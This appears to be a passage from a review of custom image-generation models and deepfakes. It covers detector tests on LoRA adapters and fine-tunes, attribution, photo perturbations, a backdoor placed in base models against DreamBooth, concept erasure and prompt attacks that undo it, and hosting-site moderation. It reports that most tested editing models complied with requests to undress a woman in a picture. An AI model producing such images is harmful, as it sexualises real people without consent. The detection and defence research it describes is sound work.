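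An adapter can leave a generator close to its base model or move it about as far away as a different model family, so file size is evidently no guide to how different a generator is. Chen and colleagues trained four adapters, one on photographs and one on anime for each of two base models, and measured how far the fingerprints moved. On their scale, models in the same family are 2.8 apart on average and models from different families 6.1. After 4,000 steps, the Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters had moved 2.2 and 1.5, less than the average distance within a family. The Stable Diffusion XL adapters had moved 6.8 and 5.3. The XL adapter trained on photographs was as far from its base model as Stable Diffusion 1.5 is from Stable Diffusion XL, and it had covered most of that distance within 250 steps. With one run per condition, it is hard to say why the XL adapters moved so much more.

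Most differences between ordinary uploads look small. Chen and colleagues registered up to 1,024 community models and tried to recognise when a set of eight pictures came from a model outside the list. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a new model's set as more foreign than a registered model's set, so guessing gives 0.5. Their best score was 0.70 with 16 registered models and 0.57 with 1,024. Identifying the right model family was much easier, with 87% accuracy on 495 community fine-tunes. However, the underlying network was trained on images from all of these community models under the single label "generated", which may have taught it to ignore their differences. A detector trained on only one variant could rate the others as more foreign.

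In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) trained detectors on pictures from between 3 and 3,333 downloaded diffusion models, most of them probably relatives of Stable Diffusion, and kept the total number of pictures at 100,000. Performance rose with the number of models and began to flatten beyond about 1,000. The rise indicates that the variants do not all look the same to a detector, but the flattening indicates that many add little new. A collection of thousands therefore seems to behave like a much smaller number of distinct generators, though still more than a handful. Training on a thousand random models also worked better than training on the ten most downloaded. Some of the benefit must come from general variety in content and image processing, because the detectors also improved on kinds of generator not used in training.

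The number of generators one person can run depends on what the detector picks up. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, studied a trace that the decoder leaves in every picture. A check with the generator's exact decoder caught 94% to 100% of images from four Stable Diffusion versions, while near-identical decoders caught 7% to 42%. Pandey did not test adapters, but an ordinary LoRA does not change the decoder, so by this trace a thousand adapters on one base model should count as a single generator. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar pattern for trained detectors, which caught models that share a decoder and struggled with others. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024), which introduced the training method, reports better transfer, even to a model with a different type of decoder. The trace is also fragile.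 Pandey's trained detectors lost 19 to 27 percentage points after one resize and a re-save as JPEG, and pictures on social media usually go through similar processing.

### Whether an attacker needs many generators

Someone who wants to fake one photograph of a politician needs only one generator that works, so the other 174 combinations don't help. Abdullah and colleagues took 16 custom models made from Stable Diffusion 1.5, chosen because they preserved quality and content, and tested each against the detectors separately. A drop in a detector's recall on one of these models shows that customisation can hurt detection, but not that an attacker gains from owning all 16.

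Owning many generators helps an attacker only if they can find out which ones evade detection. In a made-up example, a detector catches 90% of the images from eight generators and 40% from two others. An attacker who picks among the ten at random still has 80% of the images caught, while one who knows which two to use has only 40% caught. Abdullah and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the detector, in which case more generators spread the risk of detection but don't lower it on average.

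The four-premise argument is stronger than the objection suggests when applied to defenders, because a platform faces all its users at once. If a thousand people each use a different custom model, the detector has to deal with a thousand models. The size of the public collection therefore matters even if no individual ever runs more than one.

Many of those people won't need a custom model, since editing models and face adapters work from a single photograph. Hosted services can refuse requests and see what their users make, which gives people with something to hide a reason to run models at home, but they can run open editing models there too. Customisation is probably most useful to offenders for content that the standard models draw badly or that hosted services refuse.

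Most uploads are also meant for harmless purposes, such as drawing anime characters, imitating drawing styles or fixing misshapen hands. Abdullah and colleagues reply that anyone can misuse any of them. That is true of an adapter that sharpens detail or adds contrast, but hardly of one that turns every prompt into a cartoon, which is useless for faking a photograph. Because Civitai hosts so many anime models, considerably fewer models could produce a convincing photograph than the headline counts suggest. Some of the models that could still differ greatly from their base. For example, Realistic Vision 5.1, a fine-tune aimed at photorealism, did not match Stable Diffusion 1.5 in any of Chen and colleagues' sets.

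### Campaigns that could gain from variety

Abdullah and colleagues list several threats from synthetic images, including large fake-account campaigns and attempts to fool identity checks at financial firms. Unlike a single forged photograph, these operations involve many images and get feedback, because a platform removes some accounts and leaves others alone. A collection of generators becomes useful when an operator can see what survives in this way, without access to the detector.

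A larger set of pictures also gives more evidence about the generator that made it. Chen and colleagues could barely tell new generators from registered ones with a single picture (AUROC 0.63), but the AUROC rose to 0.89 with eight pictures and 0.92 with sixteen. Their method assumes that every picture in a set has the same source, so it works less well on sets with mixed sources.

Even these campaigns may need only a few generators, since one generator can supply thousands of different faces. An operator also doesn't need a private model to avoid standing out. Thousands of innocent users run FLUX.1-dev, so matching a picture to that family is weak evidence of who made it, and attempts to identify individual community models do barely better than guessing. Having several generators mainly helps an operator move on when a detector gets good at one model. For that, switching to another base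 model may help more than adding a hundred adapters to the old one.

There is little evidence that real offenders do any of this. Abdullah and colleagues took their 16 models from public sites, not from a known criminal operation. One Civitai user uploaded 975 models of real people, but the obvious reason for making so many is the number of people depicted. ALBarqawi and colleagues cite a teachers' union's report that deepfakes had affected more than 200 South Korean schools, but many people with one tool each could easily cause harm on that scale. Seized computers or platforms' takedown records could show whether organised operators switch between generators, but no such evidence seems to have been published.

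## Whether detectors recognise images from custom models

Customisation makes detection harder only if a detector trained on some custom models misses images from others. Abdullah and colleagues tested this in 2024, and every detector they tried missed many more images from other custom models than from the one it had trained on. Newer detectors do much better on the same models. However, most detection benchmarks from 2026 include few or no custom models, so there is less evidence than the number of papers suggests.

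### What detectors look for

Developers usually train a detector on labelled pictures, both real and generated. Detectors differ mainly in the information they extract from a picture before classifying it.

One kind examines frequencies. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a row of N pixels as a sum of N waves:

X_k = Σ x_n · cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k]

Here x_n is the brightness of pixel n, and X_k is the strength of wave k. Waves with higher k describe finer detail. Stable Diffusion's decoder enlarges each side of the latent eightfold, applying the same small filters at every position. This can leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. In a row of 512 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels strengthens wave 128. The DCT detector feeds the logarithms of these strengths into a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability.

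Another kind of detector learns visible or near-visible detail. Gram-Net measures texture statistics, MesoNet is a small network aimed at mid-sized detail, and CNN-F is a standard image-recognition network fine-tuned to find any traces that separate real images from generated ones. Resynthesis rebuilds the picture and compares the copy with the original. Patch-Forensics classifies small patches and works only on faces.

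A third kind of detector uses a general vision model. UnivCLIP trains a single linear layer on image features from a frozen copy of CLIP. CLIP was not trained to spot fakes, so its features should not be tailored to one generator. DE-FAKE also generates a caption for the picture and encodes both with CLIP. This should help because a real photograph contains more than its caption mentions, while a generated one contains little beyond its prompt.

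### The 2024 test on 16 custom models

Abdullah and colleagues first retrained the detectors, because they distrusted the original training data. UnivCLIP's generated training images were visibly worse than its real ones and showed different subjects, so a classifier could separate them without learning anything about generators. The researchers instead took real pictures from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of attractive web images, and used the captions as prompts for Realistic Vision 1.4, a popular fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This gave them 16,000 training images, half of them real, and 2,000 test images. They retrained seven of the eight detectors, leaving out Patch-Forensics because it handles only faces.

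They then generated 1,000 images with each of 16 other custom models descended from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Eight were LoRA adapters that adjust properties such as brightness, sharpness, contrast and skin texture. The other eight were fully fine-tuned checkpoints, mostly aimed at photorealism. The new images matched their prompts about as well as Realistic Vision's did, and their quality scores were as good or slightly better.

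The results are relative losses of recall:

ΔR = (R_1 − R_2) / R_1

UnivCLIP detected 93.9% of Realistic Vision's images but only about 54% of the LoRA images, an average relative drop in recall of 42.66%.

| Detector | What it uses | Recall on Realistic Vision | Average relative loss on other custom models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | Frequencies | 88.8% | 19.69% |
| UnivCLIP | CLIP features | 93.9% | 27% (42.66% on LoRA images) |
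| DE-FAKE | CLIP features and a caption | 94.2% | 51.35% on LoRA images |
| Gram-Net | Texture statistics | 99.1% | 38.26% to 53.92% |
| MesoNet | Mid-sized detail | 98.0% | 38.26% to 53.92% |
| CNN-F | Learned traces | 83.8% | 38.26% to 53.92% |
| Resynthesis | Differences from a rebuilt copy | 86.5% | – |

The 27% is calculated from UnivCLIP's average recall of 68.56% over all 16 models. The range in the next three rows covers those detectors as a group. One of them had the largest loss, 53.92%, so its recall fell below 46%. Gram-Net and MesoNet were almost perfect on Realistic Vision, which suggests that they had learned details specific to that model.

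Abdullah and colleagues tried two improvements. First, they added frequency measurements of the noise residual, which is what remains of a picture after a program removes its content. This cut DCT's average loss on the fully fine-tuned models from 19.68% to 14.29%, but on the LoRA images only from 19.69% to 19.21%. Second, they combined detectors, which helped more. Flagging a picture whenever either DCT or UnivCLIP flagged it raised average recall from 71.32% for DCT alone to 89.95%.

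The higher recall came with more false alarms. The combination's precision, the share of flagged images that really were generated, was 82.97%. If the test had equal numbers of real and generated pictures, about 18% of the real ones were wrongly flagged. At that rate, if a platform received 1,000 pictures and 10 were generated, the combined detector would catch nine of them and also flag about 180 real ones.

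### How far the result reaches

The main comparison measures only recall, so DCT's lead is hard to interpret, because a detector that flags more pictures of every kind also catches more generated ones. The published figures for DCT's false alarms conflict. Abdullah and colleagues' baseline table gives it 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. Their later table gives an average precision of 84.74% on the custom models, which implies that DCT flagged about 13% of real pictures. When ALBarqawi and colleagues reran DCT on the original test set, they got the same recall of 88.8% but a precision of 83.3%, which implies that it flagged about 18% of real pictures. UnivCLIP flagged about 8% in that rerun. Some of DCT's apparent resilience may therefore come from a looser cutoff for labelling a picture as generated.

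The experiment also trains the detector on only one custom model, which is close to a worst case for the defender. A company running a detector could download dozens of popular checkpoints and train on all of them. The experiment is still useful for measuring how well a detector transfers from one model to related ones.

The test also lacks an important control, because none of the 16 models is plain Stable Diffusion 1.5. The detectors had trained only on Realistic Vision, which differs noticeably from that base model. In Chen and colleagues' fingerprint tests, a later version of Realistic Vision never matched Stable Diffusion 1.5. If Abdullah and colleagues loaded the adapters into the plain base model, as seems likely, part of the drop in performance on LoRA images could come from differences between Realistic Vision and the base. UnivCLIP's results fit this explanation. Its recall on the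 fully fine-tuned models works out at about 83%, and most of those models are aimed at photorealism, as Realistic Vision is.

Abdullah and colleagues ran the adapters at a strength of 0.5 to preserve the content of the pictures, and they left out custom models that change the subject or style altogether. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of a new generator, but it excludes adapters for characters, people and drawing styles, which make up much of what users share. Such adapters at full strength would probably shift the pictures further from the training set. However, adapters for sharpness and noise act directly on the fine detail that many detectors use, so the eight tested may be harder to detect than their modest visible effects suggest.

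### Traces shared by models with one base

Adapters for one base model share its decoder and most of its other weights, so their images should carry similar traces. Abdullah and colleagues found evidence of this when they averaged the frequency spectra of 1,000 images from each group. The LoRA images and the fully fine-tuned models' images had peaks similar to those in Realistic Vision's images, while real pictures had none. The DCT detector lost almost the same share of its recall on both groups (19.69% and 19.68%), although UnivCLIP did much worse on LoRA images. If the trace comes mainly from the decoder, how a user trained the rest of the model should make little difference to it.

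DCT still missed more than a quarter of the custom models' images despite the shared trace. The trace is also easy to damage. When ALBarqawi and colleagues resized the original test images from 512 pixels to 450 and to 550, DCT's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 46.6% and 51.6%, about the same as guessing. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens a pattern that repeats every few pixels. Some uploaders also ship a checkpoint with a different decoder, as Openjourney's did, and its trace would differ even if undamaged.

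A comparison in *LoRC* (2026), which introduces a newer detector, shows that a trace can be largely specific to a family of models. AlignedForensics, an older detector from the work on aligned datasets, learns from real pictures that a Stable Diffusion autoencoder has compressed and rebuilt. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and on generated pictures, was between 97.3% and 98.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4, 2 and XL, and 98.7% on Midjourney. On DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, Adobe's Firefly and GLIDE, it was between 48.9% and 53.5%. Such a detector should also recognise images from Stable Diffusion adapters, although the comparison includes none.

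### Newer detectors on the same custom models

Two later studies reuse the 16 custom models. In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) tested D³, a 2025 detector, with its published weights. D³ passes each picture through CLIP twice, once intact and once with its patches shuffled, and classifies it by comparing the two results.

ALBarqawi and colleagues built their own detector, ViGText. It divides a picture into a four-by-four grid, and a language model that can process images writes comments on the lighting, shadows and textures of particular squares. Another network encodes each square and its frequency spectrum. ViGText then links the squares to their neighbours and to the words that describe them, and classifies the resulting graph. They trained it on the Realistic Vision images and added a test set made with eight LoRA adapters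 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Images tested | Accuracy of D³ | Accuracy of ViGText |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 1.4 | 82.0% | 99.25% |
| Eight fully fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 models | 85.2% | 98.50% |
| Eight Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters | 76.4% | 97.25% |
| Eight Stable Diffusion 3.5 adapters | – | 99.30% |

D³ did worse on adapters than on full checkpoints, as UnivCLIP had. If both sets of tests used the same real pictures, the nine-point gap in accuracy means that D³'s detection rate was about 18 percentage points lower for the adapters' images. D³'s lower accuracy on adapters weakens the explanation based on the gap between Realistic Vision and the base, because its published weights were not trained on Realistic Vision alone. The adapters' own effect is uncertain without a test on plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they clearly have some effect, since D³'s accuracy ranged from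 68.6% for the sharpness adapter to 82.6% for the contrast adapter at the same strength setting.

ViGText shows that a detector trained on one custom model can also recognise images from related models. Over all 24 custom models, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.32%, compared with 72.45% for earlier methods. LoRA images were again slightly harder to detect. ViGText's accuracy on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters fell to 92.68% with a coarser three-by-three grid and rose to 98.70% with a five-by-five grid. ALBarqawi and colleagues attribute the difference to small, local flaws in the adapters' images, which larger squares dilute.

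Surprisingly, ViGText did best on adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a transformer and a different decoder, so its adapters share little with Realistic Vision. Traits inherited from one base model can't explain this. ViGText may have learned something that generators have in common, or something about how the test was put together. In many datasets the real pictures are compressed web images, while the generated ones come straight from the model. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, compress the generated images in GenImage, a popular benchmark, to remove such a bias. Image size is an unlikely clue, because ViGText kept an accuracy of 96.4% or more after the resizing that made DCT fail.

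Running such a detector doesn't require expensive hardware. ViGText took 1.755 seconds per picture on a gaming graphics card with 8 GB of memory, so about 20 of these cards could check a million pictures a day.

These tests cover only a small part of what people use. They include no LoRA adapters for FLUX, or for Illustrious or Pony, two of the most popular bases for shared models. They also leave out deliberate evasion, which lowered the recall of all eight detectors in a separate experiment by Abdullah and colleagues.

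### Training on thousands of generators

A defender can also train a detector on images from many different generators. Park and Owens wrote a program that downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face in order of popularity, read each model's recommended settings and generated about 400 images per model. They added 19 generators of other kinds, for a training set of 2.7 million generated images and as many real ones.

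The detector was 89.2% accurate on 26,000 images from 21 generators that it had not trained on. A detector trained on GenImage, which has eight generators, reached 81.8% on the same test. Two well-known older detectors scored 51.3% and 54.0%, barely better than guessing.

Park and Owens also measured average precision, which depends only on whether a detector gives generated pictures higher scores than real ones. Their detector's average precision was 0.987 out of a maximum of 1. Accuracy was lower because it also depends on a fixed cutoff, and pictures from an unfamiliar generator may all score slightly too low to reach it. In a comparison of training sets, replacing ten popular models with 1,000 random ones improved accuracy more than average precision, so training on a wide range of custom models seems to help partly by improving the position of the cutoff. A platform could get some of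 this benefit by adjusting the cutoff when a new family of models becomes popular.

This work shows that custom models make good training material for detectors. It provides less evidence about detecting their images, because the 21 test generators are mostly commercial services and unrelated open models. Only three use LoRA, and in each case it is LCM-LoRA, which speeds up generation but adds no subject or style. Park and Owens consider the error rates too high for many critical uses and do not intend people to rely in practice on detectors trained with their data.

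A defender should not need examples from every new model, since the gains from adding models flatten beyond about 1,000. Collecting examples may therefore be less of a problem, even though Civitai's users, at the site's average growth up to January 2025, uploaded about as many models every 16 days as Park and Owens downloaded in total.

### Updating a detector as new generators appear

Retraining on millions of images for every new release would be slow, so some researchers update an existing detector instead. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, start with CLIP and adapt part of it with LoRA, here used on the detector and not on the generator. When a new generator appears, they train on a few of its images, distorting them in increasingly complex ways to get more variety. A penalty discourages changes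 to the weights that matter most for older generators. Finally, they average the old and new weights:

θ = ((T − 1)/T) · θ_old + (1/T) · θ_new

T is the number of generators so far, so each one counts equally. On a sequence of 27 generators released between 2017 and August 2024, the average accuracy was 92.20%.

None of the 27 is described as a custom model. If the averaging were applied to one custom model at a time, the thousandth model would contribute only 0.1% of the final weights, so a defender would have to group the models into families first. The method also addresses a shortage of samples, which is rarely a problem for public custom models because anyone can download one and generate as many pictures as they like.

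In *LEGO*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give each family of generators its own LoRA module inside the detector. A small network sets each module's weight for each picture. Adding a family means training one more module and readjusting the small network. The whole system needed fewer than 30,000 training images. They argue that the traces common to all generators shrink as generators become more varied, so a search for one universal trace will fail.

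That is compatible with Park and Owens's finding that a single detector improved as they added generators, because a detector can learn many partial traces, each common to some generators, even if very little is common to all of them. LEGO's practicality for custom models depends on how many modules it would need. If models derived from the same base share enough traces, one module for each popular base might be enough. But LEGO was designed around generator families, and its separate modules don't show how it would handle a heavily altered checkpoint.

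### What the newest benchmarks contain

Detectors' high scores in 2026 come mostly from tests on images from base models and commercial services. LoRC was 97.2% accurate overall across seven datasets. One of these, Synthbuster, contains images from nine standard generators, and several detectors published in 2024 and 2025 performed close to chance on it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 15 standard generators, some several years old, in *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization*.

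*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (November 2026) covers newer models. One detector in its comparison, FOX, was not trained on images from any of the generators below. It scored 99.5 out of 100 on Stable Diffusion XL and 98.0 on FLUX, but 84.1 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 79.2 on Midjourney 7. Differences of this size between official releases suggest that images from a new base model can be as hard to detect as those from many custom variants of an old one.

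Some benchmarks probably include images from many custom models without identifying the models. Cao and colleagues describe four, Chameleon, WildRF, SynthWildX and AIGIBench, that collect pictures from social media and AI-art communities. Websites have compressed and blurred these pictures, so they are a better guide to everyday performance. But when a detector misses a picture, these benchmarks can't show whether the cause was an unfamiliar adapter, an unfamiliar base model or heavy compression. Park and Owens raise the same problem about a dataset by Hong and colleagues, which gathers users' pictures from Midjourney and Civitai.

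| Study | Generators in the test | Custom models in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | 16 relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All |
| ALBarqawi and colleagues | The same 16, and eight Stable Diffusion 3.5 adapters | All |
| Shahjahan and colleagues | The same 16 | All |
| Park and Owens | 21 that were not in the training set | Three speed-up adapters |
| Wang, Lan and colleagues | 27 well-known generators, by release date | None named |
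| He and colleagues | 15 standard generators | None |
| *LoRC* (Synthbuster results) | Nine standard generators | None |
| Cao and colleagues | Seven benchmarks, four of them from the web | Probably many, unlabelled |

The best direct evidence therefore comes from 24 custom models, 16 of which were selected together before the newer base models of 2024 existed.

### Tracing an image to its source

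Attribution follows detection and relies on traces that distinguish one generator from another, whereas detection relies on traces that generators share and real pictures lack. Chen and colleagues' fingerprints identified model families well but barely distinguished individual custom models.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports much finer discrimination. It trains a small network on patches of raw pixels, and the network correctly names the model that produced a picture 98.9% of the time. Each picture takes a few milliseconds, and the computation needed hardly depends on the number of candidate models. Grouping models by the similarity of the network's internal features shows which ones descend from which, and pictures from generators outside the training set still fall into groups by source.

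The result probably differs from that of Chen and colleagues because their network was trained only to label pictures as real or generated, whereas a network trained to name the source has to retain the differences between models. If those differences are this easy to learn, a detector trained on one custom model can easily learn that model's peculiarities and treat them as marks of generated images in general. That would explain why Gram-Net and MesoNet did so well on Realistic Vision and so badly on related models.

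*Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) argues that knowing an image generator's architecture is not enough to credit an artist or investigate misuse. Juggernaut XL and RealVis XL, for example, are both fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion XL, so a system that identifies only the architecture cannot tell them apart. The paper introduces a dataset of images from ten fine-tuned models and treats identifying which model made an image as a separate task.

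Identifying which adapter produced an image is harder than identifying the checkpoint, because users can run an adapter at different strengths or combine it with others. An attribution system would have to recognise the same adapter in all these cases.

It would also need sample images from that file. An investigator can generate these if the adapter is public. If somebody trained it at home and never shared it, the investigator would need to already have several pictures from the same source. Without them, a single picture is likely to reveal the base model at most.

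## Measures against harmful custom models

Detectors can be used only after someone has made an image. Other measures apply earlier, to the photographs used to train a custom model, to the base model, or to the site that hosts the custom model. Laws now cover most of these stages as well.

### Altering photographs before posting them

Someone who posts a portrait can first run it through a program that changes the pixels slightly, so that a generator fine-tuned on the portrait learns the face badly. The change is called a protective perturbation, and it should be too faint for people to notice. In the usual formulation, the program looks for

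δ* = the δ that minimises Q(θ*), where θ* minimises Σ L(θ, x_i + δ_i) and every ‖δ_i‖ ≤ η

Here x_i is a photograph, δ_i is the change to it, and η limits the size of the change. L is the DreamBooth loss, and Q measures how well the fine-tuned model draws the person, so the protector wants Q to be low. The problem is hard because θ* results from a whole training run and changes with every new δ.

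*PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods that perturb photos of faces and are meant to stop custom models from learning them. Anti-DreamBooth alternates between training a stand-in model and adjusting the perturbation against it. SimAC uses an adaptive greedy search, and DDAP perturbs both an image's pixels and its frequencies. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, protects an artist's style instead of a face. It shifts a painting's features towards those of a different style, so that a model trained on the painting learns the wrong style.

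These tools work best when every training picture carries the perturbation and nobody has processed the files since. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can often find unaltered pictures online or take new ones, and that ordinary image processing often makes the perturbation ineffective. Since DreamBooth needs only three to five photographs, a few clean ones may be enough. Even a successful perturbation mostly lowers the quality of the output, and the person may still be recognisable. Robert Hönig and colleagues reported in 2024 that simple, widely available methods still let people imitate styles that artists had protected with Glaze and similar tools.

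The perturbation also has to be added before a photograph is posted, so a photograph posted in 2023 keeps its 2023 perturbation while the generators that might learn from it keep changing. Editing models and face adapters such as InstantID are a further problem because they copy a face from one photograph, with no training run to disrupt. A perturbation might still disrupt the network that encodes the photograph, but there is little reason to expect this from one designed against DreamBooth. For an individual, the tools take little effort to use and make misuse somewhat harder, but they don't guarantee protection.

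A related method, SIREN, embeds markers in pictures so that their owner can later show that a model was trained on them. It doesn't try to prevent the training. The markers could help an artist in a dispute over a public model, but not someone whose harasser keeps the model private.

### Changing the base model

A company can leave unwanted material out of the training data. Stability AI filtered out sexually explicit pictures for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late 2022, then loosened the filter in version 2.1 after users complained. Many of them had stayed with version 1.5.

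Filtering limits what the base model can draw by itself, but someone with suitable pictures can restore much of the missing material through fine-tuning. This takes more effort than it would if the model already had the material. Filtering also doesn't stop people from making likenesses, because any model that can draw faces can learn a particular one, and a developer can't remove faces without ruining the product.

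Concept erasure tries to remove a concept from an image generator after training. Erased Stable Diffusion fine-tunes the generator to steer away from what it would normally draw for a given word. Forget-Me-Not trains it to draw a harmless "anchor" concept when given the unwanted word. *LoRAShield* compares five such methods, whose running times range from about six minutes to more than eight hours. Several fail against people who search for unusual prompts, and one attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, finds prompts that bring erased concepts back. If a prompt alone can recover a concept, the weights still hold much of it, and further training should recover it too.

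PersGuard, a method by Liu and colleagues, is more targeted. It hides a backdoor in the base model, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. A company would collect photographs of the people or designs it has agreed to protect and add the backdoor before releasing the model. If someone later runs DreamBooth on a protected face, the label produces a preset image instead of the person, such as a picture with a warning pattern, an empty background or a different subject like Superman.

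Three loss terms produce this behaviour:

- A behaviour loss ties prompts that contain an identifier, such as "a [V] man", to the preset result.
- DreamBooth's prior preservation loss keeps prompts without an identifier working normally.
- A retention loss imitates the training that an attacker would run on the protected photographs, so that the backdoor survives it.

The third term is notable because fine-tuning would normally overwrite the backdoor. It probably works because the model already has a low loss on the protected photographs, so later training on them produces small gradients and changes the model little. Photographs of anyone else produce large gradients, which erase the backdoor and leave an ordinary custom model.

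Liu and colleagues report that all three kinds of preset result appeared for protected pictures while other subjects came out normally, and that the method protected privacy better than perturbations did. They tested it with different amounts of knowledge about the attacker, including cases where the protector did not know the label or the exact training pictures. But they assume fairly short training and concentrate on DreamBooth. The method also requires the protected person's photographs before the base model is released, so a model already released cannot help someone who seeks protection only after discovering a deepfake model of herself.

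The weakest point is that the attacker chooses the base model. Liu and colleagues concede that PersGuard cannot stop an attacker who picks a model without its backdoor, but they consider this uncommon because most people lack the computing power to train a generator and rely on public releases. This is weak reassurance, because those releases include Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev, which have no such backdoor and cannot be recalled. Resistance built into new models will matter only to the extent that people want the new models' better pictures, and older models already draw faces well enough to cause harm.

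### Civitai's rules on real people

Hosting sites can act on models that already exist, and they have changed their rules more than anyone else. Before August 2024, Civitai allowed paid requests for models and pictures of real people if the results were non-commercial and not sexual. Some request pages displayed a notice with these terms and a way for the person depicted to ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the 299 non-explicit requests for real people, but on only 58.3% of the 24 explicit ones, all of which broke the site's rules. The number of explicit requests without a notice was small, at ten.

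Civitai banned all such requests in August 2024. In the spring of 2025 it stopped creators from earning money on content with real people's likenesses and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company attributed the ban partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe, and that payment processors had been pressuring it for some time. Another host, Tensor.Art, soon restricted celebrity and pornographic models because of pressure from payment processors and called the step temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

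The most effective pressure on sites that host harmful custom models came from card payment companies. It works fast because a site that can't take money can't pay for its servers, but the affected users get no hearing, and it doesn't affect hosts with other income.

The ban removed the largest public collection of deepfake models from the site where people were most likely to find it. But Civitai gave uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before the deletions, and 404 Media found that users organised on the chat service Discord to copy the models elsewhere. More than 5,000 reached Hugging Face this way. Enforcement was also incomplete, as Ghosh and colleagues still found requests for pictures of real people on Civitai after both bans.

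One proposal is to look at requesters' behaviour as well as content, because a fifth of requesters posted more than half of the requests for depictions of real people. Moderators who reviewed the most active accounts first could cover many of these requests with little work. A newer idea is to screen the adapter files themselves. Uploaders can easily leave a name out of a description, but an adapter must contain the likeness to work. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute are therefore trying to recognise adapters for child sexual abuse material from their weights alone.

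### Editing adapters at upload

*LoRAShield* addresses a different case, in which the adapter is harmless and its creator is the victim. Someone might share an adapter of their own face or goods to sell portraits or advertise a product, and a stranger might use it to make defamatory pictures. The paper reports that a test of this misuse with other people's adapters on Civitai's online generator produced harmful pictures despite the site's rules.

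In one scheme, the creator names the concepts that the adapter must not combine with, and the site edits the file before publishing it. The edit works on the cross-attention layers, where words influence the picture. The program compares the vectors that the adapted layers produce for an unwanted concept with those for a safe one, and adjusts the adapter until the difference is small. It also looks for inputs that still produce the unwanted concept, and extends the edit to related wording. The site doesn't need the creator's training pictures, which it doesn't have.

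An edit takes about 14 seconds and uses 0.23 GB of memory. Civitai was adding roughly 9,000 models a month up to January 2025, and one graphics card would edit a month's uploads in 35 hours. The fastest of the five erasure methods takes about 350 seconds per edit and would need 36 days for the same number, although those methods edit whole generators, not adapters.

The team tests two kinds of attack, cleverly worded prompts and the addition of a second adapter that supplies the forbidden content, and reports that the protection is robust. The second attack is more worrying in principle because the effects of adapters add up, so an edit to one can't remove what the other or the base model contributes. The edited adapter can only disrupt the combined result, for example by spoiling the picture. The tests leave out attackers who retrain the adapter or move it to another base model because,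 the team argues, either would damage its quality. That is plausible for a different base model but less so for retraining, which costs about 50 cents a run.

The method's main limitation is that it needs the uploader's cooperation, and a person who makes a deepfake model of somebody else won't ask the site to restrict it. A site could edit every uploaded model, but it would then have to decide which concepts to block in each file, and deleting a deepfake model would be simpler.

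### The July 2026 report on Hugging Face

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Its enforcement has depended largely on complaints. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models made to generate sexual images of female celebrities, and the company removed some but not all. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools aimed at women in US politics, and the company did not comment.

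The most detailed evidence comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used three tests to study Spaces, the small web apps on Hugging Face that let visitors run a model in the browser.

| Test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Had a language model review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video | 3% moderated their output, none moderated prompts or input pictures |
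| Capability | Gave the models behind the top image-editing Spaces one AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain request to undress her | 7 of 9 complied |
| Demand | Set up their own image-editing Spaces for a week and logged the requests, returning only an error message | 73% of 1,081 requests were sexual |

In 83% of the sexual requests, the user wanted to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. The target was a minor in 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable public figures, which suggests that counts of celebrity models miss most of the people affected.

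The capability result is hard to dispute, because a single plain prompt was enough. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. The safeguards test covered nearly 500 Spaces and found safeguards in 3% of them, or about 15. It could have missed moderation that runs outside a Space's own code, but the capability test makes it unlikely that there was much.

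The 73% demand figure needs more caution. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because their Spaces were not advertised for adult content, but the share could be lower on a Space that works. Someone who receives an error may well reword the request and try again, and each new wording counts. People refused elsewhere may also be more likely to try an unknown tool. To protect users, the researchers logged no account or device details, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. A language model classified the requests, with manual checks on some, and it is unclear how many of the pictures showed real people.

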